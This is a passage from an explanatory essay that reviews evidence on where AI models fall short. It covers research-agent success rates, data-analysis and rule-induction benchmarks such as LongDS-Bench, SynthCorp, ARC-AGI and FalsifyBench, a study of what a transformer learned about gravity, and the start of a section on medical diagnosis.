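Success is much less consistent in ordinary research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's own agents finish a task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The company's researchers may have started giving the agents harder tasks as the models improved, in which case these figures understate the progress.

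The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report in Russian, they succeeded on 72% of tasks that involved answering technical questions and 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing models. They succeeded on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents' work often needs close supervision because tasks that look finished can contain mistakes.

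Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). METR reported a similar gap in its latest update. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong of Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the institute's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

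Reinforcement learning is a plausible explanation. A program can reward attempts at mathematics or code, but not the choice of a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent.

But the chasm doesn't run exactly between checkable and uncheckable work. Tests can check much of the code that serves models, yet that was one of the agents' worst results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another exception, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. A stopwatch settles who has won. Volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two by the time METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve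 on a recent record. The best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 per 1%, so they might have achieved about 4% for the same money. (That estimate is very rough, and newer models have appeared since.)

It may not be enough that a task's results can be checked; the check may also need to be fast and take little compute. Lean can check each step of a proof, while an idea for training a model has to be tested in a full run before anyone knows whether it works. This would be a limit of training, and better ways of judging unfinished work might remove it. So far, rising scores on mathematics are weak evidence that work without a quick check will improve at the same rate.

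The gap also appears in estimates of how long a task models can handle. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 4 hours at the same success rate in early 2026. Part of the difference is that METR times people who are new to the task, while an experienced researcher may do the same work up to ten times as fast. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the agents' work as a whole.

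### What became of earlier ceilings

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that no text-trained model, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it. He believed that no text explains this. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object. His prediction of a data limit failed because text contains a lot of indirect information about tables.

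Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. Far better models followed, but in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* he says that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, and that conventional software probably explains much of the recent progress. He also objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. This objection about reliability is fair, and OpenAI's internal figures support it. His claim about software is harder to reconcile with Greenblatt's results, since the models improved even when they had to answer immediately and without tools.

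Tao made a more cautious prediction in November 2024, when Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath and the best models solved less than 2% of it. He expected the hardest problems to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Epoch later added a harder tier, Tier 4, and AI had nearly completed it 22 months after his prediction.

Forecasts of the pace have been wrong too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits an early-2026 forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The forecast seemed too low within weeks, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, another early-2026 post, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's November update doesn't show a clear slowdown on checkable tasks, but the forecast also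 covers 2027.

Some optimistic forecasts have been off by even more. The AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, projected that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam estimates that this was too high for real work by a factor of more than 100.

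## Tests of data analysis

Data analysis combines work that a program can check with work that it can't. Suppose a shop owner asks who the shop's most valuable customers are. An analyst has to find the relevant tables, clean them, decide what "valuable" means, choose a method, write and run code, use the same definitions in follow-up questions, and explain what the results mean for the shop. Once the analyst has clean data and a definition, such as spending over £500 a year, a program can check the count of valuable customers, but whether £500 is a sensible cutoff is a matter of judgement.

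*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into data engineering, which turns raw sources into usable tables, and data analysis, which turns those tables into findings that help people make decisions. Company data are often messy. *Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026) describes realistic test tasks in which the data sit in at least two database systems, the codes that should link them don't match, and important values appear only in free text.

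In most of these tests, the agents write code and a computer does the calculations, so limits on what a model can compute in one pass explain few of the failures.

Interpretation is the hardest part to grade. Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026), in *Data Analysis in the Wild*, gave agents six government data sets without a question to answer and compared their findings with the official reports. The agents usually found the right topics, but none of the comparisons sampled scored above 2 out of 5 for matching the reports' figures. An agent gets no credit for a true and useful finding that the report left out, so low scores are weak evidence of poor analysis.

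### Keeping track of changing definitions

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep track of an analysis over a long session. It has 68 tasks built from notebooks on Kaggle, a website where people publish data sets and analyses of them. The tasks contain 2,225 requests, or about 33 each. On average, the oldest result that a request relies on is from 11 requests earlier.

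Much of the difficulty comes from definitions that change along the way. One of the team's illustrations concerns "high-activity users", whom the first request defines as those with at least 10 sessions. Suppose there are six users, with 4, 7, 12, 18, 25 and 40 sessions:

| Request | Cutoff for this answer | Users who count | Cutoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define high-activity users | 10 | 4 | 10 |
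| Update: use 20 from now on | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Temporary change: what if it were 5? | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Give high-activity users' average sessions | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Rollback: answer with the first definition | 10 | 4 | 20 |

An agent that fails to drop the temporary cutoff of 5 will give an average of 20.4 sessions instead of 32.5. If later requests compare these users across regions or predict which will leave, those answers will be wrong too, even if the code for each is correct.

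The real tasks are more complicated. In a 36-request analysis of Netflix's markets, request 24 uses the top markets from request 23 but takes their scores from request 12, which did not yet include a penalty for relying on too few directors.

The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 48.45% of requests right on average. The others, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 32% and 44%. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a task to the last. Across the five models, accuracy was 44% on requests that set up something new, 32% on updates, 29% on temporary changes and 22% on rollbacks. Rollbacks always follow earlier changes, so earlier mistakes may explain part of their lower accuracy.

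Xu and colleagues classified between 52% and 69% of each model's failures as long-horizon errors. The most common kind was a cascade, in which the agent handles the current request correctly but starts from a wrong earlier result. Agents also used the wrong version of a definition or result and, less often, forgot an earlier instruction. These results mainly suggest a limit on reliability, since in a cascade the agent can do the current step. But every cascade starts with some other mistake, so we learn more from these percentages about how errors spread than about how they begin.

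Accumulated errors can't explain all of the results. Suppose each request carries a 2% risk of a new mistake, and each mistake spoils every later answer. Accuracy would fall from 98% on the first request to 51% on the 33rd, a drop about as large as the one the team measured. But average accuracy would be 72%, far above any model's score. A higher risk would lower the average but make the drop much too large. The agents must also have failed many requests for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes. For example, GPT-5.4 averaged 78% on education data and 29% on geoscience, where the statistical work is often more complex.

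In another experiment, the researchers deleted all of GPT-5.4's variables partway through a task but left the conversation intact, so the agent had to rebuild what it needed. This helped slightly on tasks where the agent had been doing poorly and hurt a lot where it had been doing well. They conclude that a reset clears away corrupted results along with useful ones. That is plausible, but they grouped the tasks by how well the original run had gone, and a repeat of an unusually good or bad run tends to fall closer to average even without a reset.

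The software around the model also affects the score. On 12 of the tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 57% with the simple agent from the main test and 66% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Xu and colleagues used Codex to help write and check the tasks, which may have given it an advantage.

Like most tests of data analysis, LongDS-Bench has no human score for comparison, so we can't tell whether 48% is worse than a competent person would do under the same rules. It is also stricter than most clients would be, because one wrong number makes the whole answer wrong and reminders of earlier definitions were deliberately removed from the requests. A human analyst who lost track after 25 requests could ask the client which cutoff to use.

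### Mistakes before the analysis begins

The data in the Kaggle notebooks was already in a usable form, but *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes 57 tasks in which the agent also has to clean the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, scored highest, at about 40% and 39%. The team found that more attempts failed during cleaning than during the analysis that followed.

In one failed attempt, the agent had to follow a written description of how someone had cleaned a table of doctors per country. According to the description, some countries had been left out because their figures were missing and couldn't be worked out from other data. The agent instead deleted every row with a missing figure. Xi and colleagues say it failed because it hadn't explored the data enough to understand the instructions.

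GPT-5 solved an average of 39% of the tasks in a single attempt, but it solved 60% at least once in three attempts. Many of its failures were therefore on tasks that it had the ability to solve but didn't solve reliably.

Hasegawa and colleagues found similar problems when they asked specific questions about government data. The best system, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 39% of the questions completely. About a third of its errors came from failing to apply a filter that the question didn't mention. For example, a population table may have separate rows for men, women and the total, so adding up all the rows counts everyone twice. Another 23% came from converting data incorrectly, such as reading the day of a date as the month or leaving "1,234,567" as text.

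The score also depended on how the data was presented. Without the agent software, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31% when given the first ten rows of each table. Giving it the table's structure and up to 200 rows lowered the score to 28%, while a compact summary of each column raised it to 36%. More information helped only in a form the model could use, so the original failure was partly due to poor elicitation.

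### Too complex, or too few examples?

An agent with clean data can still choose the wrong method. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this with SDABench, which sorts questions by the kind of conclusion they require. They generated 50 artificial data sets from known equations so that a program could calculate the right answers. They also added 527 questions about real data.

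The table shows the percentage of open-ended questions about artificial data that two models got right. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 with 8 billion weights.

| Type of question | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: summarise the data | 94.8 | 10.3 | 87.5 |
| Inferential: does a pattern hold beyond the sample? | 67.3 | 3.5 | 66.3 |
| Exploratory: look for patterns | 53.8 | 8.3 | 46.0 |
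| Causal: what would changing something do? | 52.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Mechanistic: what process produced the data? | 47.0 | 0.0 | 52.8 |
| Predictive: estimate an unseen value | 34.5 | 0.5 | 31.3 |
| All questions | 58.3 | 5.0 | 55.3 |

Descriptive questions were by far the easiest, and causal questions were harder than inferential ones. But the difficulty of each type depended on the model and the format. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 54% of the predictive questions right, well ahead of GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's score on mechanistic questions rose from 47% to 83% when it could choose from four answers. Guessing would explain only a much smaller rise, so the model could often recognise the right mechanism when it couldn't work one out itself.

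The small model's improvement is the most useful result for the question of a ceiling. Before training, the task seemed far beyond it, and even a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored only 7%. Shi and colleagues then trained the small model on 3,600 of the questions by adjusting a small set of added weights, which brought its score within three points of GPT-5.4's.

Suitable weights therefore existed for a model of this size, and ordinary training found them from a modest number of examples. That rules out a computation limit or a training limit as the explanation for most of the original failure. The model had either seen too few examples of this kind of work or needed more examples to bring out an ability it already had. Before training, it got only 18% of the inferential multiple-choice questions right, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that some of its answers weren't usable,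 so some of the gain may have come from learning to answer properly.

The small model's training and test questions came from the same pool of question templates and artificial data sets, so the model may have learned procedures that work only on this test. The result therefore doesn't show that it became good at data analysis in general. To find out whether it did, the researchers would have to hold back whole kinds of analysis from the training data, not just individual questions.

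### Newer models and better access to the rules

Scores on older tests have risen quickly. The payments company Adyen and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made the *Data Agent Benchmark for Multi-step Reasoning (DABstep)*, which has over 450 tasks. The best agents scored 16% when it came out in 2025. According to sysdesign-wiki, an agent called DS-STAR led the public leaderboard by September of that year with 45.2%. Wizwand's *Data Analysis on DABStep hard* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 37% on the harder tasks in January 2026. These figures come from different agent software and may cover different mixes of tasks, so they show a clear rise but not its exact size. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* no longer accepts requests to validate results because a second version of the test is coming.

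Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *SynthCorp*, try to keep up with the models by generating new tests automatically. Their program simulates events at a company. A coffee shop might start recording customers' choice of milk on day 3, for example, which leaves that column blank for earlier orders and produces a memo about the new menu. A hidden log of every event makes it possible to check the answer key. In November 2026 they reported results for three models on 256 tasks, with four levels of access to the company's information:

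| What the model could use | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table and column names | 54.6% | 41.9% | 33.3% |
| The same, plus one relevant document | 71.2% | 56.2% | 42.3% |
| Search tools, over many steps | 86.6% | 76.6% | 54.6% |
| All files, over many steps | 88.8% | 77.7% | 47.1% |

With multi-step search, Gemma, the smallest of the three models, fell further behind Opus, from 21 points with only table and column names to 42 with all the files. DeepSeek's gap narrowed slightly, from 13 points to 11. Searching over many steps seems to expose the weaknesses of a small model, but these results don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that it widens the gap between Opus and both open models.

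Many of the failures in the first row reflect a data limit. For instance, a simulated music store excludes purchases by test accounts from its revenue, but that rule appears only in a policy document. Opus got 15.5% of the music store questions right with just the table and column names, which don't reveal the rule, and 94% with all the files.

Even the scores in the last row are probably too low. More than half of Opus's failures there had the right numbers in an unexpected format, such as names instead of ID codes. Counting those as correct raises its overall score to 94%.

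Some of the remaining failures are systematic. One task about a chain of coffee shops required several figures as of 21 August, including the number of customers in the Bronze tier of its loyalty scheme. On 26 August the company had moved some customers to other tiers and overwritten the main table, but another table still held the history. In all 12 runs, Opus got the other figures right but counted 880 Bronze members from the main table, when the correct number was 826. The history table appeared in its search results in two of the runs, but Opus never queried it. Language models had also written the first draft of the answer key, which contained the same mistake, and a check against the log revealed it.

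This task resembles a rollback, because the agent has to recover an earlier state of the data. A reliability limit can't easily explain 12 identical mistakes. A data limit or a computation limit doesn't fit either, because the information was available and looking it up takes a single query. Either Opus hadn't learned in training to check whether a record had changed since the date in question, or it knew how to check but nothing in the task prompted it to. Adding a general reminder to check dates would be an easy way to find out which.

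## Tests of finding patterns and rules

A policy document stated the music store's rule about test accounts, so an agent only had to find it and follow it. Often nobody has written the rule down, and a model has to infer it from examples and apply it to new cases. This ability is called induction, and it is the one most directly relevant to what a model can learn from data.

### Many rules fit any data

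Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6 with 8, because the nth number seems to be 2n. But this formula fits the three numbers equally well for any value of c:

2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

One of the brackets is zero for each of the first three numbers, so the extra part disappears. The fourth number is 8 + 6c, which is 14 if c is 1 and can be any number if we choose c to match. A longer list of examples doesn't help, because a longer formula of the same kind will fit the whole list and still allow any number to come next.

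A learner therefore has to prefer some rules to others before it sees any data. Researchers call this preference its inductive bias. David Wolpert showed in his no-free-lunch theorem that, roughly, if every possible rule is equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other. A method succeeds when it prefers the rules that actually occur or, in a test, the rules the test's makers had in mind.

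One sensible preference in learning is for short rules. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) tested whether language models have this preference, using an invented word, "bnik", with a hidden meaning. Each prompt contained 20 examples. One might say that someone with 3 of 10 apples does not have bnik of them, and another that someone with 10 of 15 does. The model then had to judge a new case. The researchers measured a rule's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest logical statement. For example, "fewer than 5" needs one operator, while "more than 5 and fewer than 10" needs three.

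As rules grew from one operator to five, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B, though the trend for Qwen2-72B narrowly missed statistical significance. The decline was gradual, and even at five operators both models did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Jacob Feldman found in 2000 that people also learn concepts more easily when their formulas are short. There are also far more long rules than short ones, so more of them fit the same 20 examples. Part of the drop may therefore come from too little data rather than from a weakness of these models, which are long out of date.

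### ARC-AGI

Chollet introduced the first ARC test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar puzzles. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right.

A simplified puzzle might have these three pairs:

- A red bar of three squares and a single blue square become just the red bar.
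- A red block of six squares and a green pair become just the red block.
- A single red square and a blue L of four squares become just the blue L.

"Keep the red shape" fits the first two pairs but not the third. "Keep the largest shape" fits all three, so if the new grid has a yellow shape of five squares and a red shape of three, the yellow shape stays. "Keep the largest shape unless it is yellow" also fits the examples, but hardly anyone would choose it.

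The puzzles are meant to be easy for people. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but has harder rules, which often combine several steps. At least two members of the public solved each of its tasks. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games that have no instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs, so trying everything lowers the score.

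| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | — | — |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | — | — |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | — | 0.5% | — |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | — |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

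Chollet and colleagues reported the first score in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The second comes from ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, and the third from R&D World. Most later scores are in ARC Prize's *Results*, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's figure of 70.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra in the adapted set-up used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game.

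Chollet reviewed that post before publication. The post calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It also acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra can efficiently build a model of how an unfamiliar game works, which is hard to reconcile with Chollet's earlier argument that language models cannot put together a new program when a problem requires one.

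### Two scores for one model

The two columns for ARC-AGI-3 differ in what the model keeps from one action to the next. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the adapted set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses old parts of the conversation when they get too long.

OpenAI had complained about the official software in July 2026. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to learn during a game because the software discarded its reasoning and cut off its older history, which ChatGPT doesn't do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it gives every model the same set-up to keep comparisons fair. In September, ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives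 the critics' view in its title.

The critics' objection is reasonable when comparing companies. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, which puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But the adapted software contains nothing about the games, so a model can't have got the rules from it. The software lets a model remember what it has already worked out, as the human players could.

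GPT-6 Astra's other results also suggest that memory is the obstacle. Its standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. With the adapted software, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning effort set to none. The adapted score is better evidence of whether a model *can* find the rules.

### Fitting the examples without finding the rule

A model can also get every example right without finding the rule. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (Zhu, 2026) describes how this happens when a model tries to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by writing a program. If the program gets an example wrong, the model often adds a special case, such as an instruction that applies only to one position in one grid. The program then reproduces all the examples but fails on the new grid.

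Zhu's remedy divides the work among separate calls to the same model. The first call describes how to read the grids, the second states the rule, and the third writes a program that follows it. If the program fails, the next call must revise the rule and rewrite the program from scratch. With ordinary repairs, GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% on the first run, and with Zhu's method it scored 60.6%. Having the model write the same kind of rule in one continuous context worked much less well. GPT-5.5's weights were the same throughout, so the ordinary method did not elicit all of its ability.

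Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built a test called Hero's Journey to separate finding a rule from succeeding by other means. The model plays a text adventure in which it must defeat a guardian. It gets accounts of earlier fights that show which weapon worked against which guardian, but it isn't told the rule. In one version, the guardian's class and role each add to the size of the weapon the hero needs. In another, one role overrides the usual rule. In half the tasks, the unstated rule concerns a step instead of a weapon, such as a ritual that some guardians require before the hero buys anything.

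The accounts always contain enough information to identify the rule, so a data limit shouldn't explain the failures. To penalise trial and error, the researchers multiply the success rate by an efficiency score. If brute force would take n attempts and the model takes t, its efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With n = 9, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the third 0.25 and on the ninth 0.

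People beat the strongest of six models by 13% on this combined measure and by 30% on stating the rule in words. However, the six models included GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash but none of the best models of 2026, and only seven people took part, each trying only some of the tasks.

Zheng and colleagues also varied how many useful accounts two of the models received. On four of the eight tasks, performance rose until there were just enough accounts to identify the rule, then levelled off even when the number of accounts doubled, as one would expect if the models were finding the rule. On another task, performance peaked with fewer accounts and then fell. It closely followed the chance of success from picking at random among the weapons already mentioned, so the models were probably copying.

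### Trying to prove a guess wrong

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other sets of three numbers. Many suspected a rule such as "even numbers that go up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12. That set fitted, but the actual rule was "any three increasing numbers". When a guess is narrower than the rule, every example that fits the guess also fits the rule, so people can find the mistake only by testing a set that the guess excludes, such as 1, 2, 3.

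*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns this into a word game, partly because models have very likely read about the original. A model might see the names of three vertebrates when the rule is "animals". It then proposes other sets of three and gets a yes or no for each. It has up to 20 turns to identify the rule.

GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models, winning 75% of 100 games. The best model without extended reasoning won 41%. GPT-5.2-Chat's current guess predicted a yes for only 27% of its tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across all 12 models, those that made more of these confirming tests won less often (correlation −0.78).

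That correlation doesn't prove that changing strategy would raise a model's score, but a prompt or further training could at least change the strategy. Other failures came from looking for the wrong sort of rule. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point considered a rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter. Bertolazzi and colleagues give no human score for their game, but many people fail Wason's version, so 75% may be no worse than people would do.

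### Recall in place of induction

A language's grammar is a good test of induction because field linguists work it out from examples. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (November 2026), Zhang, Aycock and Miyao gave models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations. The models then answered questions about its grammar, such as whether numerals come before or after nouns. In Hausa, for example, "three months" is *watanni uku*, literally "months three".

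The models could name 59% to 80% of the 195 languages from 16 pairs of sentences. Shuffling the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences barely changed the accuracy of the two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B. These models were evidently relying on what they had learned about the language before the test.

The researchers then disguised the languages written in Latin script by replacing their letters with others. The models could no longer recognise most of these languages, and correct translations now helped, but mainly when the hidden language's grammar matched that of the translations. With Japanese translations, Gemma 4 misclassified 74% of the languages that don't put the verb last as verb-final, like Japanese. Without translations, it made that mistake for 15%. English matches the hidden language on 62% of the questions, so copying English grammar can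 easily be mistaken for induction.

The last test used 24 languages that none of the models could reliably identify, and covered nearly 200 features of grammar. Always giving the answer that is most common among the world's languages would score 74.8%, and neither open-weight model beat that. When the common answer was wrong, showing them 16 sentence pairs lowered Gemma 4's accuracy from 41% to 37% and Qwen3.6's from 47% to 36%.

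Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences may not reveal every feature, so missing evidence could explain some of the errors, and relying on common patterns is reasonable in those cases. But missing evidence doesn't explain the Japanese result, where the models' answers followed the translations instead of the sentences. The study didn't include linguists' scores for comparison or the strongest models.

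### Orbits without gravity

Scientists also look for rules in numbers, usually in the form of equations. Symbolic regression searches possible formulas for a short one that fits the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to find out what a transformer had learned about gravity.

Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. To test whether it had also learned the physics, they developed a probe based on how a model generalises from a few examples of something new.

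In one of the simpler tests that use the probe, a walker starts on the first of five squares in a row, and a string of letters records its moves to the right (R) and left (L). Both R and RRL end on the second square. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, train the model further on 100 strings with the labels of their final squares, and record its predictions for other strings. They do this 100 times, with new random labels each time.

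A model that keeps track of the walker's square will give the same answer for R and RRL, which end on the same square, whatever the labels are, and will tend to give different answers for strings that end on different squares. The transformer always predicted legal moves, but on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the strings contained enough information for a network to do better.

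For planets, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and velocities instead of the walker's square. The transformer did poorly here too, often giving different answers for systems in nearly the same state and similar answers for systems in very different states.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Symbolic regression on its predictions produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. Symbolic regression recovered the correct law all five times from the predictions of a very simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

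The transformer could predict orbits without Newton's law because there is another way to do it. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone with enough past positions can fit an ellipse and continue it. Something similar happened with networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When they had to reconstruct the board, they often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the real one. Training had rewarded the networks only for predicting moves, which didn't require getting every piece right.

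*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), shows that a transformer can represent the force after all. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers as coordinates and added noise to the positions during training so that the network would learn to cope with its own small errors.

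Finally, they changed how many past positions the network could see. Two are enough for Newton's method, in which a planet's next position is approximately

2 × current − previous − (Δt)² × GM × current / r³

Here Δt is the time between positions, GM is the strength of the sun's gravity and r is the planet's distance from the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. When the network received only two positions, a linear formula could recover the force from the network's internal numbers almost exactly, with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. When it received 100, a linear formula could recover the shape of the ellipse almost as accurately, but the force less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9.

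This test is weaker than Vafa's because it shows only that the network represents the force, not that it would use the force in a new task. The sun's gravity was also the same in every example, which makes the force easier to learn. Even so, the reply makes a ceiling an unlikely explanation for the original failure. The networks that saw 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately than those that saw two. Training for accurate predictions therefore favoured the ellipse, which is a good rule for orbits but of little help with questions about force.

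Knowing the law doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, either. In a small experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave 450 positions of a planet to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the force at 10 of them, and had the models predict the rest. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces. In principle one value was enough, since multiplying it by the squared distance gives a constant that determines all the others. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was surely in the models' training data, so either they didn't recognise that it applied or they made mistakes in the hundreds of calculations.

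### Finding rules or practising puzzles

Keeping test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, which have the same format, and on many more that they generate themselves. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 don't reliably carry over to a new format. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that gap may come from the memory and exploration that ARC-AGI-3's games require, but the gap is too large for ARC-AGI-2 to be a good measure of rule-finding in general.

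ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence. A player has to discover each secret game's rules during play and can't learn them by practicing on other games. Practice can teach a model how to look for rules, but that is a real ability, and people also improve it through practice. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people, so it can't have succeeded by brute force.

How far this ability extends beyond such games is unknown, because nobody has published results for the strongest models of late 2026 on Hero's Journey, FalsifyBench or the language test. The complexity of the rules doesn't explain the failures on those three tests. "Animals" is a simpler rule than many in ARC-AGI-2, and the order of a noun and its numeral is simpler still. The models usually chose the wrong rule because they copied an example, never tested a guess that was too narrow, or assumed that an unknown language works like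 a known one. Of these experiments, only the one with "bnik" made the rule itself longer step by step, and the performance of the 2024 models it tested declined gradually.

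## Tests of medical diagnosis

Doctors learn partly from stated rules and partly from cases, and an experienced doctor often recognises a disease without being able to say exactly how. Diagnosis is therefore a good test of whether a model can learn from data what experts know.

Rare diseases provide few examples. If a hospital sees 100,000 typical people a year, about two of them will have a disease that affects one person in 50,000. The information about a patient is nearly always incomplete, because patients forget symptoms and doctors order only some of the possible tests. The correct answer may not be known until weeks later, when a biopsy result arrives or a treatment fails, so nobody can check a diagnosis as quickly as a proof or a move in a puzzle.

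The task's difficulty also depends on how the model gets the facts. A finished case write-up is the easiest to work from, because its author usually knew the diagnosis and chose the details accordingly. A live medical record contains whatever staff have noted so far, including irrelevant entries and mistakes. In a conversation, the model has to ask for the facts, and the patient may not know which symptoms matter.

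### Published cases and emergency records

Brodeur and colleagues (2026) used both write-ups and records in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in Science. They first gave OpenAI's o1-preview 143 difficult published cases and asked it to list possible diagnoses. The list included the right one in 78.3% of cases. Asking for a list is more lenient than asking for a single answer, but doctors also use such lists to decide what to test for next.

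The model might have read some of these cases in training. It listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of cases published before its training cut-off and 73.5% of later ones, which is not a statistically significant difference. But the percentages imply that only 34 cases were published after the cut-off, so the real advantage on older cases could be as large as about 20 percentage points. The comparison makes it unlikely that the model was mostly repeating memorized answers, though memory may have helped. The team also used six unpublished cases, which avoids the problem but is a very small sample.

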